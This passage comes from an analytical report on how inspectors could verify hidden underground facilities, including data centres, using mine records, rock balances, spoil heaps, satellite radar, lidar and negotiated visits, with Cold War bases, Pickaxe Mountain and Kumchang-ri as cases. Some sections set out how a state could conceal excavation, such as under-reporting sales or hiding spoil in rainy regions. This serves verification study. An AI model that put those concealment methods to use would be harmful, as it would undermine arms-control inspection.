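Underground data centres were a small business before 2026. Jones found in early 2025 that companies were asking about bunkers, but the builders could not name a completed project. One security expert Jones interviewed recommended keeping copies of the data at several ordinary sites instead, which gives good protection at a fraction of the cost.

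After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon was still repairing them and told customers to move their data elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Copies in other regions protect data but do not replace a country's own computing capacity, so the older advice is less useful to a government that wants AI chips within its borders.

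The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reports that Emirati officials will probably spread most of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi across the country and may build some parts underground. They are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, including those for military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. The first phase alone is due to reach 1 GW. Putting that phase underground at Intacture's ratio would mean digging out 10.5 million m³, about as much rock as came out of the Gotthard Base Tunnel. Denser halls would require much less digging, but the excavation would still be huge.

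The mountains are in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which already quarry and export large amounts of rock, so a builder there could sell spoil through the existing trade. Using old mines elsewhere would avoid most of the digging. Miller (2026) notes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that most underground data centres occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters.

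This change makes inspection harder. If many states bury data centres to protect them from drones, an underground site will no longer be suspicious in itself. A state that has declared one buried facility will also be able to claim that the crews, equipment and rock from a second belong to the first.

### Comparing output with the surveyed void

A working mine produces records that a secret tunnel does not. Customers pay by weight, landowners or governments often collect royalties (a payment for each tonne removed), and many authorities publish production statistics. The State of Ohio, for example, produced a report for 2004 that listed limestone and dolomite operators with sales or production, county by county. From these records an inspector can calculate how much space the mine should contain:

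expected void = (rock sold + rock in stockpiles + waste taken out) ÷ density of solid rock

Surveyors then measure the void, ideally with a laser scanner. If more rock has left the mine than the measured void accounts for, they may not have seen every room. If the void is larger than the reported output implies, the likely causes are unreported sales or mining before the records began. A miner has an ordinary motive to under-report sales, because it saves royalties and tax.

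In a large mine, errors in the balance can easily exceed the volume of a data centre. The table uses the lower estimate for SubTropolis, 5.4 million m³, and shows how far some plausible errors would shift the balance.

| Source of error | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Pillars counted as open space | 940,000 m³ |
| Density anywhere from 2.5 to 2.7 t/m³ | 420,000 m³ |
| Ceiling height wrong by one foot | 340,000 m³ |
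| 5% of sales missing from the records | 270,000 m³ |
| Shale removed from one cave but not recorded | up to 150,000 m³ |

A laser survey would remove the errors in pillars and ceilings, and rock samples would reduce the error in density. Missing sales are harder to correct, particularly in a mine that has been open for 80 years. Records can also end up with a company that doesn't control the space. Hunt Midwest, for example, sold its share of the mining business to Martin Marietta in 2014 but kept SubTropolis. The comparison works much better over a short period, because inspectors who scan a mine one year and again the next need only the sales records for the months in between.

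A state could still report less rock than it had sold and leave the matching rooms off the plan, so that the sales figure and the plan agreed. To detect this, inspectors would need records from private firms, as in Paris, such as customers' invoices or sales of explosives. A state-owned cement works could take the rock without leaving any such records.

### Comparing mine plans with visits

Even a perfect balance between the rock removed and the volume of the declared rooms would show only that the rooms exist. Someone has to go inside to find out whether any of them holds computers.

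Inspectors can find a large facility efficiently by visiting places at random. At a ceiling height of 4.9 m, the example complex would cover about 10 hectares, or 8% of SubTropolis. If inspectors could choose any spot on the plan, fewer than 40 random choices would give them a 95% chance of landing inside it. They would need roughly 700 choices for a facility the size of LightEdge's. For small sites, they would do better to start with rooms that have heavy power cables, new ventilation or locked doors.

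Random visits cannot find a room missing from the plan, but the regular grid makes it easy to notice a solid wall where the next room should be. Miners sometimes stop for good reasons, such as poor rock or a property boundary, so inspectors would have to ask for an explanation and perhaps drill through the wall. Older mines are likely to have less regular layouts and incomplete plans, and flooding or roof falls can make parts of them too dangerous to visit.

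### Why a lack of fresh spoil proves little

Many of these spaces are older than satellite imagery. Miners had left Parkville by the end of the 1940s and the Pennsylvania mine by the early 1950s, according to Miller and the Center for Land Use Interpretation, so comparing an elevation model from 2000 with a current one would show no change from that digging. An earlier model would not help much, because the rock never formed a deposit and the ground above a stable mine does not move.

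Converting an old mine can still produce spoil. Emery Sapp & Sons dug more than 200,000 cubic yards (153,000 m³) of shale out of one part of SubTropolis before building there. At 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 9,000 to 14,000 truckloads, depending on whether the contractor measured the shale loose or in place. But the spoil does not have to leave the mine. Startland News reported seeing piles of shale in areas still under development, and a secretive builder could leave it in unused rooms.

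The same method would work for a new excavation next to an old mine. The example complex would produce 800,000 m³ of loose rock, enough to fill about half of the undeveloped space at SubTropolis. Trucks could move the rock from one part of the mountain to another without passing through a gate, and an inspector looking for fresh spoil on the surface would find none.

Old mines also shorten the warning time. Digging the example complex would take about four years. Hunt Midwest advertises a data centre shell with power in 90 days, and customers at Lefdal usually move in about 12 months after signing a contract. A state that owned a suitable mine could therefore wait until an agreement was in force before deciding to cheat. From the start, inspectors would need a register listing the dimensions and present use of each existing mine, bunker and cavern.

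## Cold War bases: excavated rock after half a century

Military caverns belong on such a register too, because many are large enough for a data centre and some already have power and cooling. They also show what happens to excavated rock over several decades. Cheyenne Mountain in the United States, the Muskö naval base in Sweden and Project 816 in China are all large Cold War excavations, but their builders took very different approaches to secrecy.

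### Cheyenne Mountain: a canyon under a car park

Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado contains a command centre for NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. *Airmen operate America's fortress* (Chavana) reports that miners started in 1961, finished the excavation in 367 days and produced more than 460,000 cubic yards (352,000 m³) of debris. SAH Archipedia, an encyclopedia of American buildings, gives the weight of the rock as 693,000 tons, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2016) gives it as nearly 700,000.

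If these are US tons, the rock weighed about 629,000 tonnes. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, it came from a hole of 233,000 m³, a little under half the volume of the 500,000 m³ example complex. Chavana's figure is 51% larger than the hole, a normal swell for blasted granite, so it must be the loose volume.

The dimensions of the base support this. Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain nuclear bunker* describes three main chambers, each 588 feet long, 45 feet wide and 60.5 feet high, crossed by four narrower ones. Treated as rectangular boxes, with each crossing counted once, they have a volume of about 177,000 m³. The access tunnel adds roughly 50,000 m³, if the parts with no published width are as narrow as the south entrance. The total is within 3% of the figure calculated from the weight. The agreement is partly luck, since arched roofs would reduce the total and the water reservoirs would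 increase it.

Military Wiki, citing a January 1967 newspaper article, also reports that the original 412-space car park stands on 470,000 cubic yards (359,000 m³) of granite "dumped in a canyon". These sources are weak, but the volume nearly matches the total debris. Settled fill should take up less room than loose debris, so the newspaper probably gave the volume dumped rather than the surveyed volume of the finished fill.

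The car park, a flat area beside a mountain road, therefore has about 870 m³ of rock beneath it for each car. At 30 m² per car, including the lanes, it would cover 1.2 hectares, and the fill would average 29 m deep if it lay only beneath the car park. The fill must have sloping sides, so it probably covers more ground at a smaller average depth.

The base's construction was public, so nobody had to find it by looking for its excavated rock. Thirteen companies bid for the excavation contract, and American newspapers reported a miners' strike there in December 1961. *Underground Headquarters* (1963), a captioned photograph in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, showed workmen surveying inside one of the chambers. Three years later the US government published a 74-page engineering report, *Methods And Costs Of Constructing The Underground Facility* (Howes, 1966).

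### Muskö: a public base with no account of its rock

The Swedish navy built the Muskö base on an island south of Stockholm because its ships were an easy target in the middle of the capital. Work began in 1950, and the king opened it in 1969. GlobalSecurity.org's *Naval Base* puts the excavation at 1.5 million m³ of "rock mass" but doesn't state whether that is the volume of the hole or of the broken rock.

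*Muskövarvet* (Jansson and Markstedt, 2002), a Swedish government inquiry, gives the floor area inside the mountain as about 52,000 m², which allows a partial check of the 1.5 million m³ figure. Spread over that area, this volume would mean rooms averaging 29 m high. Even the two largest docks are only 24 m high, and much of the rest consists of workshops, stores and offices.

Roads inside the mountain could account for the difference. *Naval Base* describes "two miles of road", which may be a mistranslation of two Swedish *mil*, or 20 km. With an assumed cross-section of 50 m², 20 km of road would take up 1 million m³. The other 500,000 m³ would give the rooms a reasonable average height of just under 10 m. If the roads are only two English miles long, they take up about 160,000 m³, and 1.5 million m³ looks much too large. The figure might then be a weight in tonnes copied with the wrong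 unit, in which case the hole is only about 556,000 m³. The longer roads are the more likely explanation, but a guess about a translation is too uncertain to use in a rock balance.

Neither source reports where the rock went. The shipyard has 950 m of quays and piers outside the mountain, and builders on a rocky island commonly use spoil to make level ground behind a quay. The rock could also have gone under roads or into the sea. If 1.5 million m³ is the volume of the hole, the placed rock would cover about 20 hectares to a depth of 10 m. It would attract little notice as harbour land, because people expect the ground there to be flat and artificial.

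The base itself was easy to notice. A 3 km road tunnel links the island to the mainland, and the navy opened the tunnel to the public in March 1964, five years before the base officially opened. By 2002 the government was trying to transfer the shipyard to private industry, so the inquiry published the dimensions of the docks and described the 6,000-volt electricity network, which has full backup power, and the seawater cooling system. A state that wanted to convert such a base into a data centre would need to excavate little more rock.

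### Project 816: a secret plant beside the Wu River

Project 816, inside a mountain near Baitao in the Fuling district of Chongqing, was meant to produce plutonium for Chinese nuclear weapons. The government approved it in 1966 and cancelled it in 1984, before any reactor had run. The Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), a US government translation of Chinese television reports, describes more than 20,000 soldiers digging round the clock for eight years. They removed 1.51 million m³ of rock and left a reactor hall almost 80 m high.

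Lin (林, 2015) gives the same volume and adds that the rubble would make a wall one metre high, one metre wide and 1,500 km long. Wang (王, 2021) repeats the comparison in *走进“816”重温时代记忆*, a feature in the *Chongqing Daily*. Such a wall has a volume of 1.5 million m³, so the comparison restates the original figure rather than providing a separate measurement.

The 1.51 million m³ is probably the in-situ volume, because Lin uses a standard Chinese term for excavation quantities, which engineers usually measure in the ground. The television reports put the tunnels' total length at 21 km, so an in-situ volume implies an average cross-section of 72 m². If the figure was for loose rock with a swell of 60%, the excavated space was about 944,000 m³ and the average cross-section was 45 m². Either average is possible in a complex with both narrow passages and huge halls, so the length does not show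 whether the figure is for in-situ or loose rock. Wang gives the length as 25 km, which lowers both averages.

None of these accounts records where the rock went. Spread 10 m deep, it would have covered 12 to 20 hectares. The soldiers may have tipped it down the river bank or used it to make level ground for roads and factory buildings. The Three Gorges reservoir has raised the water level of the lower Wu, so rock left at the water's edge could now be under water.

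| | Cheyenne Mountain | Muskö | Project 816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported amount | 693,000 tons | 1.5 million m³ | 1.51 million m³ |
| In-situ volume, best estimate | 233,000 m³ | 1.5 million m³ | 1.51 million m³ |
| In-situ volume, lowest plausible | 233,000 m³ | 556,000 m³ | 944,000 m³ |
| Construction | 1961–1966, with most digging in the first year | 1950–1969 | 1967–1984, with about eight years of intensive digging |
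| Where the rock went | A canyon near the entrance | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Visible today | Car park and tunnel entrances | Docks, quays and road tunnel | One preserved entrance and a 150 m chimney |
| When outsiders learned of it | During construction | By 1964 | 2002–2010 |

The Chinese state kept the plant secret for decades. Wang reports that Baitao disappeared from maps. According to Lin, the builders used the 150 m chimney partly to release smoke that would hide the site from above. Zheng (2022), in *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing’s Mountains*, quotes a local driver who knew nothing of the plant until the government revealed it in 2002. Other accounts date the declassification to April 2003. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* (2010) also notes this disagreement.

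Foreign specialists learned of the plant later still. *Project 816* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) reports that it had never appeared publicly before it opened to tourists in April 2010. Until then, experts had known of only two Chinese plutonium production sites. More than sixty thousand people had worked on the project.

### The works that analysts took for a dam

American analysts may have photographed Project 816 while soldiers were digging it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Possible Dam Under Construction Near Pai-tao-chen China* (1971) describes a large construction site on the Wu River ("Wu-chiang"), about 87 km east of Chongqing. "Pai-tao-chen" is an older spelling of Baitao town.

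The analysts counted about 380 buildings and at least 200 vehicles or pieces of equipment on the two banks. They also identified a large concrete plant, a new road bridge and what was probably a narrow-gauge railway. On the east bank they saw an excavation about 91 m long and 15 m wide. They thought it might be the start of a dam, which could supply electricity to the southern Sichuan Basin.

No dam stands at Baitao today. The place and date fit Project 816, which had been under construction for about four years, but the note mentions neither a nuclear plant nor a heap of spoil, and the works could have belonged to something else nearby. If they were part of Project 816, the analysts recorded almost everything that a big underground project needs on the surface but mistook it for a dam project. The mistake was reasonable, since dams also need bridges, concrete and thousands of workers. Any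 rock on the site would also have suggested a dam, because dam builders excavate rock and often build with it.

The same kind of photography worked better near Beijing. Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) reports that American satellites identified the entrance to the Xishan command bunker in 1984, when military construction troops were removing huge quantities of rock and dirt during an upgrade. The entrance was heavily guarded and the workers were soldiers, so a dam or a quarry was an unlikely explanation. Seeing the work in progress also gave analysts much more evidence than a grassy bank would have given them 40 years later.

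### How quickly plants cover the rock

Plants are slow to return to disturbed desert land. *Disturbance and plant succession in the Mojave and Sonoran Deserts of the American Southwest* (Abella, 2010) reviewed 47 studies of land damaged by fire, clearing, road building and other causes. On average, perennial plants took an estimated 76 years to regain their former cover and about 215 years to regain their original mix of species. Much of that land still had some soil, so a heap of bare rubble would probably take longer.

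Plants cover fine material much sooner in a wetter climate. *Interactions between soil development, vegetation and soil fauna during spontaneous succession in post mining sites* (Frouz, Prach and colleagues, 2008) compared unplanted coal-mine heaps, aged 1 to 41 years, near Sokolov in the Czech Republic. The youngest had only sparse plants, those in their second decade had willow shrubs, and the oldest had young forest of birch and aspen. From the air, such a heap would look like woodland within about 30 years. It might still stand out as a patch of birch among older oak or spruce, because the first trees to arrive can live for many decades.

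Rain does not help plants much if the rock cannot hold water. Dinorwig, a slate quarry in one of the wettest parts of Wales, closed in 1969, and large parts of its tips are still bare because water drains through the gaps between the slabs and there is little fine material for roots. On tunnel spoil, plants should likewise spread faster over the chips and fines from a boring machine than over coarse blasted blocks, unless the builders cover the blocks with soil, as the Brenner builders plan to do at the Padastertal.

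Freshly broken rock also differs in colour from weathered surface rock. In wet places, lichen, moss and dirt darken it over a few decades. In deserts, the dark mineral coating found on old stones takes thousands of years to form, so a pale heap can stand out for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. A state that wanted to hide its spoil would do better to dig in a rainy, forested region, provided it covered the rock with soil.

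### Finding overgrown heaps from the air

Lidar can record the shape of a heap even where trees hide its colour. Fernández-Lozano, Gutiérrez-Alonso and Fernández-Morán (2015) combined lidar with aerial photographs to map Roman gold workings in the Eria valley in north-western Spain. Channels and other earthworks were still recognisable under vegetation after nearly two thousand years.

Software can now do part of the searching. In *Mapping the Topographic Features of Mining-Related Valley Fills Using Mask R-CNN Deep Learning and Digital Elevation Data*, Maxwell, Pourmohammadi and Poyner (2020) trained a program to find the sloping faces of valley fills left by coal mining in the Appalachian mountains. They gave it only a lidar map of slopes and tested it on areas not used in training. On average, it found more than 85% of the real fills (recall), and more than 85% of its detections were real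 (precision).

The program did much worse on older elevation models made from aerial photographs, scoring below 60% on every measure. This is a problem for studying Cold War sites, because most places have no lidar from that time. A modern scan shows the current shape of the ground, but dating a heap usually requires old maps or photographs. Without them, the oldest tree on the heap gives a minimum age.

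Software can also detect smaller marks, such as old mining pits. Gallwey, Eyre and colleagues (2019), in *Bringing Lunar LiDAR Back Down to Earth*, searched for these pits in Britain with a program first trained on craters on the Moon. It found 80% of the pits on a map with 50 cm cells and 83% on one with 25 cm cells, and fewer than one in five of its detections were false. Heaps vary more in shape than pits and are harder to describe to a computer, so these rates may not apply to tunnel spoil.

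Some heaps of tunnel rock can be found without software. Workers built the Blea Moor railway tunnel in northern England in the 1870s, partly by digging shafts down from the moor above. The rock they hoisted up still lies in mounds beside the shafts, and walkers can trace the tunnel's line by following the mounds.

### A visible heap that nobody recognises

Walkers at Blea Moor know what the mounds are because the railway is on the map. Without it, they could mistake the mounds for old quarry waste or glacial debris. Lidar can detect such mounds, but someone still has to work out why they are there.

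Even with better detection, inspectors would spend most of their time on ordinary sites. Suppose a region contains 1,000 large fills, one of which came from a secret cavern. A program as good as the one tested in the Appalachians would have about an 85% chance of flagging that fill, but it would also flag about 850 ordinary fills and about 150 places that were not fills at all. An inspectorate could visit these 1,000 sites over several years, and almost all would have ordinary explanations. The program would also probably miss the car park at Cheyenne Mountain, because it looks for the terraced slopes of coal-mine fills, and a paved canyon may not have any.

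The volume of a fill can be a better clue than its appearance. Few builders would pay to bring in 870 m³ of rock for every parking space, so an inspector who measured the depth of the Cheyenne Mountain fill would have good reason to ask where the rock came from. Measuring the depth requires a map of the canyon from before 1961 or a line of boreholes through the car park. An inspector would order boreholes only if something else had already raised suspicion, such as guards, a power line that serves no visible building, or a former worker.

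Excavated rock is much easier to find once the site is known. The United States has released photographs from the spy satellites it flew between 1960 and 1984, a period that covers all the digging at Project 816. Analysts had some of these photographs in 1971, but they were looking at a dam. Many of the frames overlap, so analysts can use them to measure ground height, usually to within several metres. A researcher who started at the preserved entrance and compared the photographs year by year could probably find where the soldiers tipped 1.51 million m³ of rock, even if that place is now under trees or the reservoir.

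## Pickaxe Mountain and Kumchang-ri: suspected sites and their spoil

Analysts who studied Baitao in 1971 saw that something large was under construction but misjudged what it was. Analysts face a similar problem today at Pickaxe Mountain in central Iran, although the Iranian government announced the project and satellites have photographed it from the start.

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop for assembling centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz, Iran's largest known enrichment plant. Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Iran would build a larger replacement inside a nearby mountain. Crews began digging late that year at Pickaxe Mountain, called Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Farsi, about 2 km south of the plant. *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026) reports that Iran has never let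 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inside.

A smaller tunnel complex, dating from 2007, lies under a neighbouring peak. Albright and Burkhard (2025), of the Institute for Science and International Security, write in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that Iran has never explained the exact purpose of this complex either. The Washington institute has tracked the mountain's spoil heaps, roads and entrances in satellite images since 2020.

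### The heaps outside the portals

The first heaps grew quickly, and by January 2022 the institute expected a very large complex. Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) judged in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* that it would have deeper halls than Fordow, Iran's other underground enrichment plant, and could have much more floor space than the workshop it was replacing.

Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Imagery Update*, examined images from March and May of that year. The heaps had hardly changed since November 2021, so they concluded that crews had largely finished digging. A probable concrete plant suggested that workers were now lining the tunnels. One heap near a possible fourth entrance was still growing quickly, but they linked its growth to levelling the ground and building a road. They thought the site might be ready to start operating in 2022.

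More than three years later, the facility was still not operating, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. When a spoil heap stops growing, the main digging may be over, but that is a poor guide to when a facility will open. Water had been running out of one of the eastern tunnels since at least November 2021, and unexpected ground conditions there may explain part of the delay.

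In 2023, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted four entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, two on each side and all about 6 m wide and 8 m high. *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes two large mounds to the west and one to the east.

By 2025 analysts disagreed about whether the heaps were still growing. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites that June but did not visibly attack Pickaxe Mountain. Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*, which summarises a September *Washington Post* investigation, cites the heap's continued growth as clear evidence of tunnelling. A week after the *Post* published, Albright, Burkhard (one of the *Post*'s experts) and Faragasso instead described a "shift"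 in the eastern heap in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. They thought crews were finishing one entrance and had used rock to cover the extension of another. They also thought the site was in a late stage of construction and was neither expanding nor speeding up. In a footnote, they complained that the *Post*'s headline and opening had exaggerated.

Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, agreed with the *Post*. In *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, he compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that the *Post* and the television programme *Frontline* found evidence of continuing tunnelling.

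Part of the difficulty is that a heap can change size for more than one reason:

change in heap = new spoil − spoil removed or reused

If crews dug out 10,000 m³ of solid rock, the heap would gain about 13,000 m³ once the rock had settled. If they also took 13,000 m³ from the heap to bury an entrance, its size would not change and the digging would not show. Crews can also make a heap grow without digging, by moving rock from another heap. To tell these cases apart, analysts would need to measure heights across the whole site before and after. Neither Rodgers nor Albright and colleagues published such measurements.

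### How radar registers roads and traffic

Rodgers and Douglas Comstock followed the site over a longer period in CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. They combined six years of radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites with optical images from Sentinel-2, and compared the results with much sharper photographs from 9 July and 9 August 2026.

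A radar satellite sends microwave pulses down at an angle and records how strongly the ground reflects them back. It works at night and through cloud. A smooth, flat surface reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, as a tilted mirror would, and looks dark in the image. Rough ground scatters part of the pulse back and looks brighter. A wall on flat ground looks very bright, because the pulse bounces off both surfaces and returns to the satellite. Sentinel-1 uses a wavelength of about 5.5 cm, at which ground with bumps lower than about 1 cm counts as smooth. A fresh heap of blasted rock, with blocks tens of centimetres across, is very rough.

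To find changes, analysts compare the echo from the same patch of ground on two dates, usually in decibels:

change = 10 × log₁₀(new echo ÷ old echo)

When an echo doubles in strength, it rises by 3 decibels. Radar images also have a random grain, called speckle, because the waves reflected by the many stones in one cell can reinforce or cancel each other. Averaging 16 independent measurements cuts this noise to a quarter. Analysts can average over a stretch of road or over several months of images, but the more months they include, the less precisely they can date a change.

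Sentinel-1 detects changes traffic makes to the ground along a mountain road, such as ruts, spilled gravel and wider verges, and it may pick up groups of parked vehicles. It cannot count the trucks using the road, because it passes over only every few days and records the site within seconds.

A smooth paved road often looks darker on radar than the stony desert beside it, although CSIS says that graded roads reflect radar brightly. A stronger echo along a road may therefore come from walls, coarse gravel or vehicles instead of the paving. CSIS also lists vehicles, materials, compaction and traffic as possible causes.

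Sentinel-2 records visible and infrared light in pixels as small as 10 m across. Freshly exposed soil and rock usually reflect these wavelengths in different proportions from weathered ground, so the images can show where crews have cut a new road or tipped spoil. A one-hectare heap covers about 100 of the smallest pixels.

### Three phases of work

CSIS divides the site's history into three phases.

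| Period | Change in the images | CSIS's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Much change, including in the amount of bare soil | Heavy construction as crews first built up the site |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, except in late 2025 | Consolidation |
| January 2026 onwards | Stronger echoes along every road, less bare soil | Heavier use of the site, not new digging |

Combining radar and optical images matters most in the third phase. New roads and fresh digging would normally expose more soil. In 2026 the radar echoes grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank, so CSIS concluded that crews were using and hardening ground they had already cleared.

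The sharper photographs support this. They show new concrete on the roads and outside the entrances, which had stronger protection around them than in September 2025. Crews had also flattened the spoil heaps and taken some of the rock away. CSIS describes this as typical of a site where the builders have moved on from excavation, and thinks the crews were probably fitting out the tunnels.

That is the most likely explanation, though the shrinking heaps are weaker evidence for it than the new concrete. Crews still digging could have trucked the rock away as fast as it came out, or put it under the new roads. Fresh rock dumped on an old heap would also expose no new ground. CSIS does not report where the removed rock went, so nobody can compare the amount taken away with the amount that had been there.

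The dates are also uncertain. Albright and Burkhard thought the main digging was largely over by November 2021, while CSIS places the change from excavation to fitting out in 2026. CSIS found a quieter period from April 2024, which fits the institute's view of 2025 better than the *Post*'s, but it also writes that Iran dug faster between June and September 2025. Some of the disagreement may be about terms, since one group may count work on a new entrance as excavation and another as finishing. An inspector who wanted to arrive after the digging ended but before equipment was installed could therefore be years too early or too late.

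### Heap size and depth

The most widely repeated figure for Pickaxe Mountain is the depth of its tunnels, which the James Martin Center estimated in 2023 at 80 to 100 m from the size of the heaps and other satellite data. CSIS objects that tunnels would produce the same volume of spoil whether they ran upwards, downwards or level. Depth indeed cannot be calculated from a heap alone, but the estimate did not rest only on the heaps. Maps of the mountain, for example, show how much rock would lie above a level tunnel at any distance from its entrance. If the tunnels slope downwards, they could be deeper than the estimate. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran's nuclear centrifuges from bombing* puts the tunnels more than 300 feet down but also gives them a 5,275-foot shield of rock, a figure that is probably the mountain's height above sea level.

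The type of rock might offer a better clue. CSIS calls the mountain granite, whereas Scientific American describes andesite, a hard volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. If geologists knew the height of each band, they could use the mix of rock in the heaps to infer which levels the tunnels had reached. But they would need samples from the heaps, which Iran has not let anyone collect.

### Archived images of a removed heap

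Iran flattened the heaps too late to hide them, because satellites had been photographing them for more than five years and the images remain in archives. Without those images, paving and new buildings might eventually have made the ground look like an ordinary yard.

An analyst can still choose a date when the heaps were at their largest and compare an elevation model made from archived photographs from that date with the Copernicus model, whose data predate the digging. Dividing the volume of the heaps by the placed factor gives only a minimum volume for the tunnels, because crews may already have used some rock elsewhere. Measurements from a series of dates would account for more of the total, as long as analysts measured the whole site and did not count rock twice when it moved between heaps.

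Archived images also help analysts reconstruct the history of a site they have only just noticed. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that the institute identified new tunnels near Behjatabad, 62 km from Pickaxe Mountain, in November 2026. Its analysts used earlier images to date the first visible work to December 2025 and a new road to January. A tunnel was taking shape on the eastern edge by April, and another became visible in the west about two months later. An image from July 2024 shows the area before any of this work.

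The coverage is uneven, however. Sentinel satellites photograph most land regularly, but in too little detail to measure a small heap. The sharpest commercial satellites photograph only where their operators point them, so a site that nobody suspected may have few good images. If the builders dumped rock and removed it between two of those images, the archive would not show the heap.

Companies can also withhold images without deleting them. CSIS writes that no optical images taken after President Trump's threats in July 2026 were for sale when it published its study, although the study includes one from August. An international inspectorate would need its own copies, or a contract that guaranteed access during a crisis.

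### What remains unknown at Pickaxe Mountain

None of these methods has settled what the tunnels are for. CSIS gives three likely explanations: Iran may be building the centrifuge workshop it announced, adding a uranium enrichment plant, or moving other work there, such as turning uranium into metal. The same tunnels could serve all three purposes.

In 2026 Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges or their parts into the mountain the previous autumn. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It saw only construction vehicles and no tightening of security inside the site, which it took as signs that the facility could not yet enrich uranium. But parts could be stored there before the facility was working, and a covered truck carrying them would look much like one carrying building supplies.

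The uncertainty also makes it harder to judge whether Iran has kept its promises. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. CSIS found that construction at the mountain continued at a high rate while the memorandum applied. Whether that broke the promise depends partly on whether the tunnels belong to the nuclear programme, which satellite images cannot show. In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that such images were not enough and called for IAEA inspectors to visit, but his government kept them out.

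According to Cook, Trump said in November 2026 that if the United States resumed its attacks, it would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe Mountain, but that it had not recently seen "any real activity" there. Activity may have fallen since CSIS's last images in August, or Trump may have meant something other than construction.

### Kumchang-ri: from heaps to a model reactor

American officials got inside a suspected site at Kumchang-ri, in north-western North Korea. A secret reactor there would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for energy aid.

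*Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of Kumchang-ri, dates the first suspicions to 1989, when satellite photographs showed pipelines and tunnels under construction. The army crew at the site had also built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Some analysts thought the spoil heaps were large enough to imply space for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They also thought the dams and pipeline could supply cooling water.

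The suspicions reached the press in August 1998, when the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that intelligence analysts expected a reactor or reprocessing plant within two to six years, though national security officials had not reached a conclusion. That October, an opposition politician in Seoul predicted that North Korea would soon be able to produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

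The Federation of American Scientists page *Kumchangni* repeats South Korean reports of a 400,000 m³ excavation that could hold a 200-megawatt reactor. That is four-fifths the size of the 500,000 m³ example complex, and removing the rock would take about 40,000 truckloads. The page does not explain how the volume was estimated. If it came from measuring loose heaps with a swell of 60%, the space underground would have been only 250,000 m³.

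In *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019), Joel Wit, the State Department official who led the first visit, recalls that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts calculated the volume of the dirt piles to help estimate the size of the underground space. Shortly before the team left, the analysts showed it a plastic model of the mountain, with a peak that lifted off to reveal a cavern containing a nuclear reactor. The Central Intelligence Agency and others considered the evidence circumstantial.

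Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had travelled widely in North Korea, also urged caution at the time. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that the country used underground facilities for many purposes. He thought intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and he called for an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

### Negotiating access

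The talks took almost six months. North Korea at first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to open it, according to NTI. Its officials also said the site served national security, but denied any nuclear purpose. They refused to call the event an inspection, which they considered an infringement of sovereignty, so the two governments agreed on a "visit".

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the deal of 16 March 1999, in which North Korea promised "satisfactory access" to the site in May and further visits to address concerns about its future use. The United States agreed to a project to improve North Korea's potato harvest.

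Accounts differ on whether the United States also gave food in exchange for the visit. NTI writes that North Korea accepted food in place of cash and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the visit. American officials insisted that food aid was purely humanitarian. The United States had already given 500,000 tons in 1998, before the deal, so much of the food would probably have come anyway. Still, the timing must have made the visit easier for North Korea to accept.

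The two sides also agreed that the Americans could measure and videotape all the underground areas of the main complex and photograph certain buildings on the surface. The talks almost collapsed because the North Koreans suspected that a laser device for measuring the tunnels was for spying.

### What the visits established

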